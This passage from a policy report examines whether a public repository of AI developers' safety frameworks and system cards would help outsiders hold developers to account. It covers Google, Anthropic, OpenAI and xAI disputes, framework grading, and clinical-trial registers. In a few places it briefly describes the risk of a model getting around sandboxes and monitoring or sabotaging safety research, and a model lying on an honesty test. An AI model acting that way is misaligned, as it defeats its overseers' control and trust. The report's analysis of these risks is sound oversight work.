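The campaign group PauseAI compiled a timeline of what happened next. On 28 April, Google updated the card to mention "third party external testers", but neither the card nor the further reports it published up to June named them. Google's longer report seems to have come out in late June, according to a later Fortune article (2025). In August, a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". (AISI is the British government's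 AI Security Institute.) The reply doesn't make clear whether the institute tested the model before its release.

Outsiders had found all the main problems without a repository. A journalist noticed within about two weeks that the model card was missing, a think-tank adviser judged the eventual card thin, and campaigners noticed the sentence about external testers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most closely watched models in the world, and a less famous one might not have received this attention.

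A repository would have shown from the first day that the model card was missing, and would later have added Google's explanation that the release was "experimental". It would also have kept both versions of the card, from before and after 28 April, so that readers could check the change themselves instead of relying on a campaign group's account. If several developers had called their public releases experimental, readers could have seen that this was becoming a common way to postpone a report.

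However, the repository couldn't have shown who the testers were or what they found. Nobody could make Google publish sooner, either, because its promises were voluntary. Google released more information after the criticism, but it had said in the spring that a longer report was coming, so it isn't clear how much the criticism achieved.

SB 53 now requires a covered developer to publish its report by the day it deploys a model. But access for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer could argue that an "experimental" release doesn't need a report yet. That would be hard to argue about a model open to all of Google's free users, but a developer might try it for a smaller preview.

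A more recent dispute about Google was harder for outsiders to see. Gallagher gives the Midas Project's side of it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance".

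The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on this model before it was announced. She may be right, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. A repository that used Google's description would have listed the update under Gemini 3 Pro, which already had a model card, and so would have shown nothing missing.

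### A changed promise: Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted by PC Gamer). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards for each, and that Anthropic would stop development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

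Anthropic gave its reasons publicly. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive made a similar point to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead".

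According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. His account still matters to outsiders, because they rely on the company's judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

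In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also promised measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on Risk Reports and their external review. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic now has more to explain to its critics, but they no longer have the clearest promise they could judge it by.

Outsiders needed little help to find this change, since Anthropic announced the new policy and journalists reported the lost pledge within a day. Anthropic also keeps a public list of the policy's current and earlier versions. For several of them, including 2.2 and 3.1, it supplies a "redline", a copy with the changes marked. It supplies none for version 3.0. That is understandable, because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite and a redline would mostly show the old text crossed out and replaced, but readers had to match the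 old commitments with the new ones themselves.

The post *Side by Side Comparison of RSP Versions* introduces a website its author built for comparing versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) side by side. The author read them all in a little over an hour and concluded that the tone had shifted from commitments towards something more like a reporting policy. The author also thought that Anthropic had already broken many of the earlier commitments. The post gives a general impression and doesn't list the breaches, so a reader would need to check the claim against the texts.

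A repository would have added only a little here. It could have offered a neutral comparison on the first day. It could also have shown which models Anthropic released while the pledge was in force, which matters for judging whether the company ever came close to having to pause.

A repository would have been more useful for the Frontier Compliance Framework, the policy Anthropic wrote for SB 53, than for Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. California can enforce only the framework, yet Zhu couldn't retrieve its first three versions, while old versions of the voluntary policy are easy to find.

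No one could have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge. SB 53 lets a company weaken even its legally binding framework, as long as it publishes the change with a justification. Gallagher considers this a gap in the law. A repository can make such a change more embarrassing, but that only deters a company that would rather keep its promise than explain why it gave it up. Anthropic had an explanation ready, and many people in the industry agreed with at least part of it.

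Close scrutiny might also make companies promise less, because a developer that expects outsiders to catch every breach is safer being vague than making a firm commitment. Comparing companies side by side would at least show which ones were vague, and a large customer might then prefer a competitor.

### An alleged breach: GPT-5.3-Codex

In the two previous cases, outsiders complained about voluntary promises. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was about whether OpenAI had broken the law.

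GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, calls this a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but couldn't rule this out because the model had passed the cut-off on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks at each threshold alongside "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". For High cybersecurity, the guidelines include safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. These safeguards would protect OpenAI from a model that, for example, sabotaged the company's safety research while employees were using it.

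The risk column describes two dangers. People could use the model to launch many more cyberattacks, and the model itself could get around the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to control it, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to cause severe harm such as a cyberattack.

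In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored internal use after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy a "Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. The company also said it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

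Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported on 10 February that the Midas Project had alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI told her that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. It said the model had completed the full testing process and hadn't shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability and should have clarified the rule before the release.

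The wording favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put the condition about autonomy in the risk column but not in the safeguards column, so a reader who looked up the requirements for High cybersecurity would have found no exception. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. But OpenAI's reading has some merit. The safeguards are supposed to match the risks beside them, and the only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards would address depends on long-range autonomy.

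Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence depends on the model's lack of autonomy, and the company says in the card that it has no robust way to measure this. Outsiders can't settle the question from the two documents.

The outcome is also hard for outsiders to follow. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. Her article reports an allegation and a denial, but no finding by any authority. A repository should describe the dispute the same way and add a ruling only if an authority with the power to make one publishes it.

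As with Anthropic's pledge, outsiders didn't need a repository to find the problem. The framework and the system card were public, and OpenAI itself pointed out the discrepancy. A repository would have been more useful afterwards. OpenAI intended to rewrite the disputed passage, so a saved copy would let a court or a researcher consult the wording in force in February. Readers could also check OpenAI's later system cards to see whether the company applied the same interpretation each time, and look up how other developers handle internal use of models that are good at hacking.

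The legal position changed in May, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under the new laws. The company identifies it as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

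The second of the new document's three tiers for cyber offence uses much the same words as the old High threshold, but the new tier tables contain only descriptions and examples, with no list of required safeguards. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety measures and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Someone bringing the Midas Project's complaint about a model released today would probably find less to rely on in the new document. OpenAI may apply the same safeguards as before, but the promise that California can most clearly enforce has become less specific.

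A tracker can easily miss a change like this. The text that ConductAtlas compared for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework in August 2026 had only eight sentences. The framework runs to about twenty pages, so the text was evidently the short announcement, and the comparison wouldn't have shown a change to the framework itself.

More precise promises make breaches easier to spot but don't necessarily prevent them, as Gallagher's account of xAI shows. In August 2025, xAI said in its framework that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. California couldn't penalise xAI under SB 53, which wasn't yet in force.

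### What public documents add when the regulator has the full ones

The European Commission can now do much more than outsiders can. In August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

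The public learned little from the requests. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered by the European Commission's first inspections*, the Commission confirmed it had been in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but didn't say whether either company had received a formal request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* points out that asking for information is not the same as publishing findings. The law also restricts what officials can disclose from the replies, so a repository could record that the Commission had sent the requests but probably not much about the companies' answers.

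In Europe, the AI Office can read the full reports and demand whatever is missing, such as test results that a company left out of its public summary. Public versions would still be useful for several reasons.

A public repository lets outside readers do some of the searching for free, which helps because the AI Office has a limited number of people to read the reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small watchdog group compared the GPT-5.3-Codex system card with the developer's framework within days, and an official could have started from its analysis.

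Outsiders can also formally report their findings to the regulator. Article 89 of the AI Act allows companies that build on a general-purpose model to complain to the AI Office about its provider, and the complaint must set out the relevant facts. A small software company can't see the full EU Model Report, but it could point out that the published summary describes a safeguard the company can't find in the product it bought.

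A public repository also helps authorities that have no general right to read the AI Office's confidential files, such as the British lawmakers who wrote to Google and the officials who enforce the laws in California and New York. If they all use the same public documents, with the same version numbers, they can at least be sure they are discussing the same text.

California's SB 53 prohibits certain false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a published document can itself be evidence. The Attorney General may need to establish exactly what a company told the public on a particular day. A confidential report might prove that a statement was false, but it can't show what the company published. If the company has since replaced the web page, a dated copy held by someone else would be valuable.

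Public documents also help people hold the regulator to account. Bovens developed his definition for public bodies like the Commission, which has to answer to the European Parliament and the courts. If the Commission never opens a case against a company, a member of the Parliament can ask why, but a general question will probably get a general answer. The Commission would find it much harder to dismiss a question about a particular promise in the developer's framework and a particular passage in its model report. It may still have to keep part of its answer confidential, but it would have to say whether it had looked into the matter.

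Some complaints based on public documents will be wrong. A test that seems to be missing may be described in full in the confidential report, and officials will spend time finding that out. A repository could reduce such complaints by stating clearly when a document is only a summary. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the AI Office could also go further than outsiders can by asking for the internal evidence on the model's autonomy or testing the model itself.

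## How informative are the documents that developers publish?

An outsider can read most safety frameworks and learn which risks a company watches for and roughly how it decides whether to release a model. It is much harder to learn how much risk the company will accept, or exactly what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

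If a company matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, it would score 54%, three times the median. None does, so most of them could probably write much better frameworks by borrowing from each other.

### How the researchers graded the frameworks

In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for safety frameworks with seven broad criteria, such as robustness, and grades from A to F. They did not apply it to any company. The criteria don't specify what a company has to write for its framework to count as robust, for example, so graders must rely heavily on their own judgment.

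SaferAI used 65 narrower criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: whether the company covers the known risks, looks for new ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: whether it states how much risk it will accept, and sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and for the safeguards they require.
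- Risk treatment: whether it describes its safeguards in advance and checks that they work.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the company.

A company gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for a partial answer and 50% for a moderate one. More thorough answers get 75%, 90% or 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers then average the scores, weighting each criterion by how much they think it matters.

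One researcher scored governance and another scored the other three groups. Two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, along with any passages they relied on. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

The standard is deliberately demanding. Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop these practices, so Anthropic, which scored 34%, could not easily have met the standard.

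### Amazon's score, step by step

Amazon scored 18%, the same as the median. Its total is the average of its scores for risk identification (11%), risk analysis and evaluation (16%), risk treatment (23%) and governance (21%).

The table shows how the researchers arrived at the 11%. A "risk model" here means a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm.

| Criterion | Weight | Amazon's score | Points | Main reason |
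|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main known risks | 20% | 25% | 5.0 | Includes weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but not manipulation or loss of control |
| Justifies leaving risks out | 20% | 0% | 0.0 | Gives no reasons |
| Looks for unknown risks | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | Says expert testers help it spot emerging capabilities, but doesn't commit to searching for new kinds of risk |
| Publishes its risk models | 16% | 10% | 1.6 | Describes dangerous capabilities, but not the steps from capability to harm |
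| Explains how it builds risk models | 16% | 4% | 0.6 | Focuses on severe harms, but has no stated method |
| Has outsiders check its risk models | 8% | 25% | 2.0 | Promises to work with governments and experts on threats, but not to have them validate its models |
| Total | 100% | | 11.2 | |

The researchers seem to be mistaken in the first row when they write that Amazon leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, since Amazon's weapons category explicitly includes both. Correcting this might raise the score a little. Readers can catch such errors because the researchers quote the relevant passages from the framework.

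Amazon did much better on protecting its models from theft. It got 74%, the highest of the twelve, because it wrote nearly three pages on its security measures and named the encryption standards it uses. But it got 0% for how often it tests its models, since it promises only to test "on an ongoing basis" and before major updates.

Some scores depend heavily on the grader's judgment. Amazon got 50% for involving external auditors because outside specialists test its models for safety and security. But testing a model isn't the same as auditing a company, and another grader might have given Amazon 0%, which would have lowered its total by only about one percentage point.

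The total also measures what Amazon has written, which may differ from what it does. If Amazon justified its choice of risks as well as OpenAI does, its score would rise to about 20%, even if it didn't change how it handles any risk.

### What the frameworks leave out

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model can go ahead. They scored much lower for giving the numbers an outsider would need to judge those decisions.

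All twelve scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. A precise tolerance might be a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI gives the death or grave injury of thousands of people as an example of severe harm, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to get around them may succeed. Two people could therefore read the same system card, disagree about whether the company should have released the model, and be unable to resolve the disagreement using the framework.

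Some promises also depended on what competitors were doing. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. To check whether a model had crossed it, a reader would need to know what every other company's models could do.

The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% but a company that matched the best of its peers would score 75%. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies could probably adopt these practices now. In risk analysis and evaluation, a company that combined the best existing practices would still score only 39%, perhaps because there are no good methods yet for measuring some of the risks.

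The two highest scores may also overstate the quality of the frameworks that California can enforce. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, not the separate frameworks that the two companies now use to comply with SB 53. They chose Anthropic's policy over its compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive.

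There doesn't seem to be an equally detailed review of the documents that companies have written specifically for SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice, or of their system cards. SaferAI left model cards out of its study partly because their depth varies so much, even within one company, that grading them consistently would have been difficult.

### Two broader indexes

Two other groups regularly grade AI companies, using evidence beyond the companies' safety frameworks. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, news reports and companies' answers to a survey, so they could consider what companies did as well as what they promised. Most of the reviewers are academics. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel rejected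 OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table compares these grades with SaferAI's scores for the five companies that both groups graded.

| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 | Future of Life Institute's overall grade, July 2026 |
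|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first and xAI last of these five, but they disagree about the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because its framework made more explicit commitments on some points, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also considered matters such as governance and information sharing, where Google DeepMind did better. Some companies had also revised their frameworks between the two assessments.

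Eight companies appeared in both the summer 2026 edition and the previous one, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025. Four of them got a lower overall grade in 2026, three kept the same grade, and only Meta improved.

The letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The test has also changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts 33 indicators in an earlier edition and 37 in the latest. The 2024 edition covered only six companies, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

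Stanford University's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. Many of the indicators concern training data, computing power or how people use the models, so the scores are a better guide to a company's general openness than to the quality of its safety documents.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average score |
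|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public sources that the researchers searched | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | Original 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for seven; the researchers' own search for six | Revised, some of them stricter | 40.7 |

The sharp rise and later fall in the averages may not reflect only changes in companies' openness, because the researchers changed their method both times. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised the indicators and set stricter requirements for several of them.

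They also added four companies in 2025, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. Those two scores explain only part of the fall in the average, which would still have been about 46 without them.

Mistral's score dropped by 37 points. It had submitted a report in 2024 but didn't in 2025, so some of that drop may reflect the limits of what the researchers could find on their own. Meta submitted a report in 2025 and still lost 29 points. Stricter indicators might account for some of Meta's loss, but at least some companies did become less open. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

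### Could a repository give false assurance?

Even a complete repository of frameworks and system cards, all correctly dated and labelled, could leave the public worse off if people trusted the documents' claims more than they did when the documents were scattered. Usually nobody independent has checked those claims. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might see that the supplier had published everything the law requires and assume that someone had checked the contents. A company that promised only "appropriate" safeguards would also have as complete an entry as one that promised specific safeguards, although its promise would be much easier to keep.

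California's SB 53 doesn't remove this problem, because developers write their own frameworks and the law doesn't require an independent party to confirm their test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework. A violation would be harder to prove if the framework's promises were vague.

xAI's record shows how misleading a framework can be when someone reads it alone. xAI had promised to share the results of its evaluations, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. It had also included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework, then removed them from the final version in August. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. SaferAI nonetheless gave xAI 75%, equal to the highest score, for its commitment to report its risks publicly, because it was grading the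 text and not the company's conduct.

Defenders of a repository can reply that vague promises are easier to recognise next to specific ones. Amazon promises to test its models "on an ongoing basis". Naver, a South Korean company with a much lower overall score, promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Anthropic also gave a fixed interval and a limit based on computing power in the version that SaferAI graded. A reader who saw the three promises together would notice that Amazon had left itself free to choose when to test. The same comparison would show that OpenAI, second overall, is weak on this point, where it scored 0%.

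Comparison might also raise standards, since a company can hardly call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest, so even the leading developers could learn from the others. However, a company with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because it is less likely to have to act on them soon.

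So far, the scores over time give little support to the hope that comparison raises standards. SaferAI tracked revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind during its study, and both companies weakened some of their commitments. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced references to three internal councils that reviewed its decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger points. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), these results suggest that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have established a durable alternative.

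Companies sometimes respond when outsiders compare them. They published new information for Stanford's index in 2024, and five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in 2025. But publishing more information when someone asks for it is easier than making a promise that could delay a profitable model. Standards might also have fallen further without the public grades, and none of these studies can rule that out.

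A repository could reduce the risk of false assurance by stating on every entry whether anyone independent has checked the document. If it displayed grades, it would also need to name the grader and the version of the framework graded. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the index's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. Readers need a similar warning about system cards, which contain the developers' own accounts of their tests.

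### What reading the documents cannot settle

Even a careful reader usually can't tell whether a company ran its tests as described, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities, or whether the company set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A company could score well with SaferAI for clear thresholds that were set at the wrong level.

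Longer system cards wouldn't necessarily be more informative. Wan and colleagues found that companies report many evaluations of their flagship models but often explain too little for outsiders to reproduce them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its model's training data overlapped with the test data. If the training data included the test questions and answers, a high score may reflect only memorization.

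External evaluators can check some of this by running the tests themselves on the model version the company plans to release. They need enough time and access, and they must be free to publish results the company dislikes. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0% on a commitment not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. None scored above 25% for having outsiders review its methods for testing capabilities.

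Auditors can look at internal records that evaluators may never see, so they could check, for example, whether a company finished its tests before deciding to release a model and whether it left out the worst results. G42 promises a yearly external audit of whether it has followed its framework, and Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. But an audit of compliance alone wouldn't show whether the company had promised the right tests.

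Independent researchers with access to the models could look for dangers that the company and its auditor had not thought to check for. Most companies' frameworks contain little evidence that anyone else is looking for such dangers. SaferAI gave nine of the twelve companies 0% for their plans to identify previously unknown risks before releasing a model, and gave the other three no more than 10%.

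## What have public registers in other fields achieved?

Public registers have the longest record in medicine. In early 2018, about half of the drug trials that should have posted results on the EU's register had done so. By early 2024 the share was almost 85%, though the register was not the only cause. Two newer European collections, both about online platforms, have fewer visible achievements so far.

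### Clinical trials

A company or university that tests a drug on people may have little reason to publish a disappointing result. Doctors who see only the published trials may then think the drug works better than it does. The United States and the EU therefore require the organisations in charge of many trials to post the results on a public register within a year, even if they also publish them in a journal.

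The American register is ClinicalTrials.gov. Congress passed the reporting law in 2007, but for a decade people disagreed about which trials it covered. A more detailed rule settled most of these disagreements in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rule and can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked the first 4,209 trials due to report results under the new rule. By September 2019, sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of the trials, but had met the deadline for only 40.9%. The on-time share had stopped improving in July 2018. US government trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. The researchers estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, and found no sign that it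 had collected any.

The EU Clinical Trials Register covers drug trials since 2004, apart from most early-stage safety trials. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that 49.5% of the 7,274 trials due to report results had done so. Commercial sponsors had reported results for 68.1% of their trials, compared with 11.0% for universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Large American companies also report more reliably than academic medical centres, and Tidmarsh points out in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that they usually have departments for dealing with regulators.

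The European figure may overstate compliance. Of the 11,531 trials that the register listed as finished in every country, 29.4% had no completion date, so nobody could tell whether their results were late. Only about 22% of the otherwise eligible trials in this group had results. A sponsor could therefore stay out of the count by leaving the completion date blank. American law closes this loophole by holding sponsors to whatever they enter, so a sponsor is in breach even if a trial looks overdue only because of a wrong date.

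### What the public trackers changed

The Oxford researchers who ran both studies also built two public websites that show which sponsors are late. The American site opened in February 2018. RAPS (2018), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the site would rank the sponsors with the most overdue trials and estimate the fines the FDA could have imposed. The Bennett Institute's *The EU TrialsTracker is live* (2018) announced the European site that September.

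The European tracker takes the latest end date on a trial's entry, then adds the year that sponsors have to report and four weeks for administrative delays. If the register still has no results after that, the trial appears as overdue on the sponsor's page. The researchers had to match many sponsor names by hand, because one company might appear as both "GSK Ltd" and "GlaxoSmithKline Limited". If the dates are missing or contradictory, the Bennett Institute labels the trial "inconsistent data" rather than accusing the sponsor of being late.

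The table shows how reporting changed. The two registers have different rules, so it makes more sense to follow each one over time than to compare them with each other.

| Date | Due trials with results, EU register | Due trials with results, US register |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 49.5% | |
| September 2018 | 51.1% | |
| September 2019 | | 63.8% |
| April 2022 | Over 81% | |
| Early 2024 | Just under 85% | 77.4% |

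The April 2022 figure comes from TranspariMED's *Strong progress on trial reporting in Europe*. More than 3,300 trials still had no results at that point. The latest European figure comes from DeVito (2024), *New study*, and the latest American one comes from the newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*.

British universities provide the best evidence on what caused the European rise. In January 2019, the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to more than fifty universities and other public bodies. He asked them to post their missing trial results by the summer and warned that the committee would call persistent offenders to a public hearing. Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*, followed 20 of the universities and found that, on average, each had reported 29% of its due trials in October 2018 and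 91% in June 2021.

The average of 29% understates the starting point because it counts each university equally, and several had only one or two due trials. Across all the trials combined, the share still rose from about half to over 90%.

Keestra and colleagues mainly credit Parliament. They cite an assessment of 26 major European research institutions, which had reported an average of only 28% of their drug trials. The British universities had also made far less effort on ClinicalTrials.gov, which the committee's letter didn't cover, and had posted results there for only about 10% of their trials. But almost none of those trials came under the American reporting law, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, so the universities may have been responding to the letter, to their legal duty or to both.

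The tracker probably mattered because it helped get Parliament involved. DeVito, who helped build it, says his group's work sparked the hearings in Britain. He has an interest in saying so, but *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* also describes a tracker and an advocacy campaign that together eventually led policymakers to demand change from institutions.

The same team built a tracker for the United States that was updated daily, but the FDA did much less to support it. The share of trials with results still rose by almost 14 percentage points between 2019 and 2024. The tracker may have caused some of that rise, though sponsors of older trials also had more time to report late, which may explain part of it.

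Researchers obtained 58 preliminary warnings that the FDA sent to sponsors about particular trials between 2013 and April 2021, and found that 90% of the recipients promptly supplied what was missing, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says*. The FDA chose whom to warn, so other sponsors might not have responded as well. A plain reminder seems to have a smaller effect. In a 2014 randomised experiment, sponsors posted results within six months for 24% of the trials whose investigators were emailed a reminder, compared with 14% of the others.

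The FDA has sent few of these preliminary warnings. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 between 2013 and April 2026, although more than 1,500 trials were overdue in September 2019. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices of noncompliance lists eight formal notices, the first from April 2021, and no fines for them. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* explains that after a campaign group petitioned the FDA, it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but wouldn't commit to imposing fines.

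In March 2026, the FDA (2026) tried a broader approach, sending messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law still had no results.

Europe's progress also didn't carry over to its next register. Under a law that took effect in 2022, sponsors must post results on a new site called CTIS, and national regulators can penalise those that don't. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* covers the first 234 trials whose results were due there. Sponsors reported 116 on time and 20 late, and posted no substantive results for the other 98. Bruckner's team also found 47 "results" documents that left out a main outcome, the number of participants or both. He says sponsors could upload almost any PDF because regulators never checked the contents.

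Despite their gaps, the medical registers contain information that readers can't find elsewhere. DeVito's team searched for the results of 500 European trials and found them for 383. For 55 of those, the results were available only on the EU register. A repository of AI safety documents would offer information that isn't available elsewhere only if it kept files that developers had since removed.

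### The Transparency Centre for disinformation

The EU's Transparency Centre for disinformation looks more like the proposed AI repository, because it holds long reports in which companies describe their own work. The Code of Practice on Disinformation was adopted by 34 signatories in 2022 and later had 44, according to *CoP Monitor*, a review by FuJo, a research institute at Dublin City University. Large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year. Both groups provide figures and written answers in a common template, and a permanent taskforce of signatories keeps the code up to date.

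Companies have reported regularly under this system. By spring 2025, the large platforms had filed five rounds of reports. The European Commission noted that the earlier reports were still on the site, so readers can follow what Google or TikTok has said over several years.

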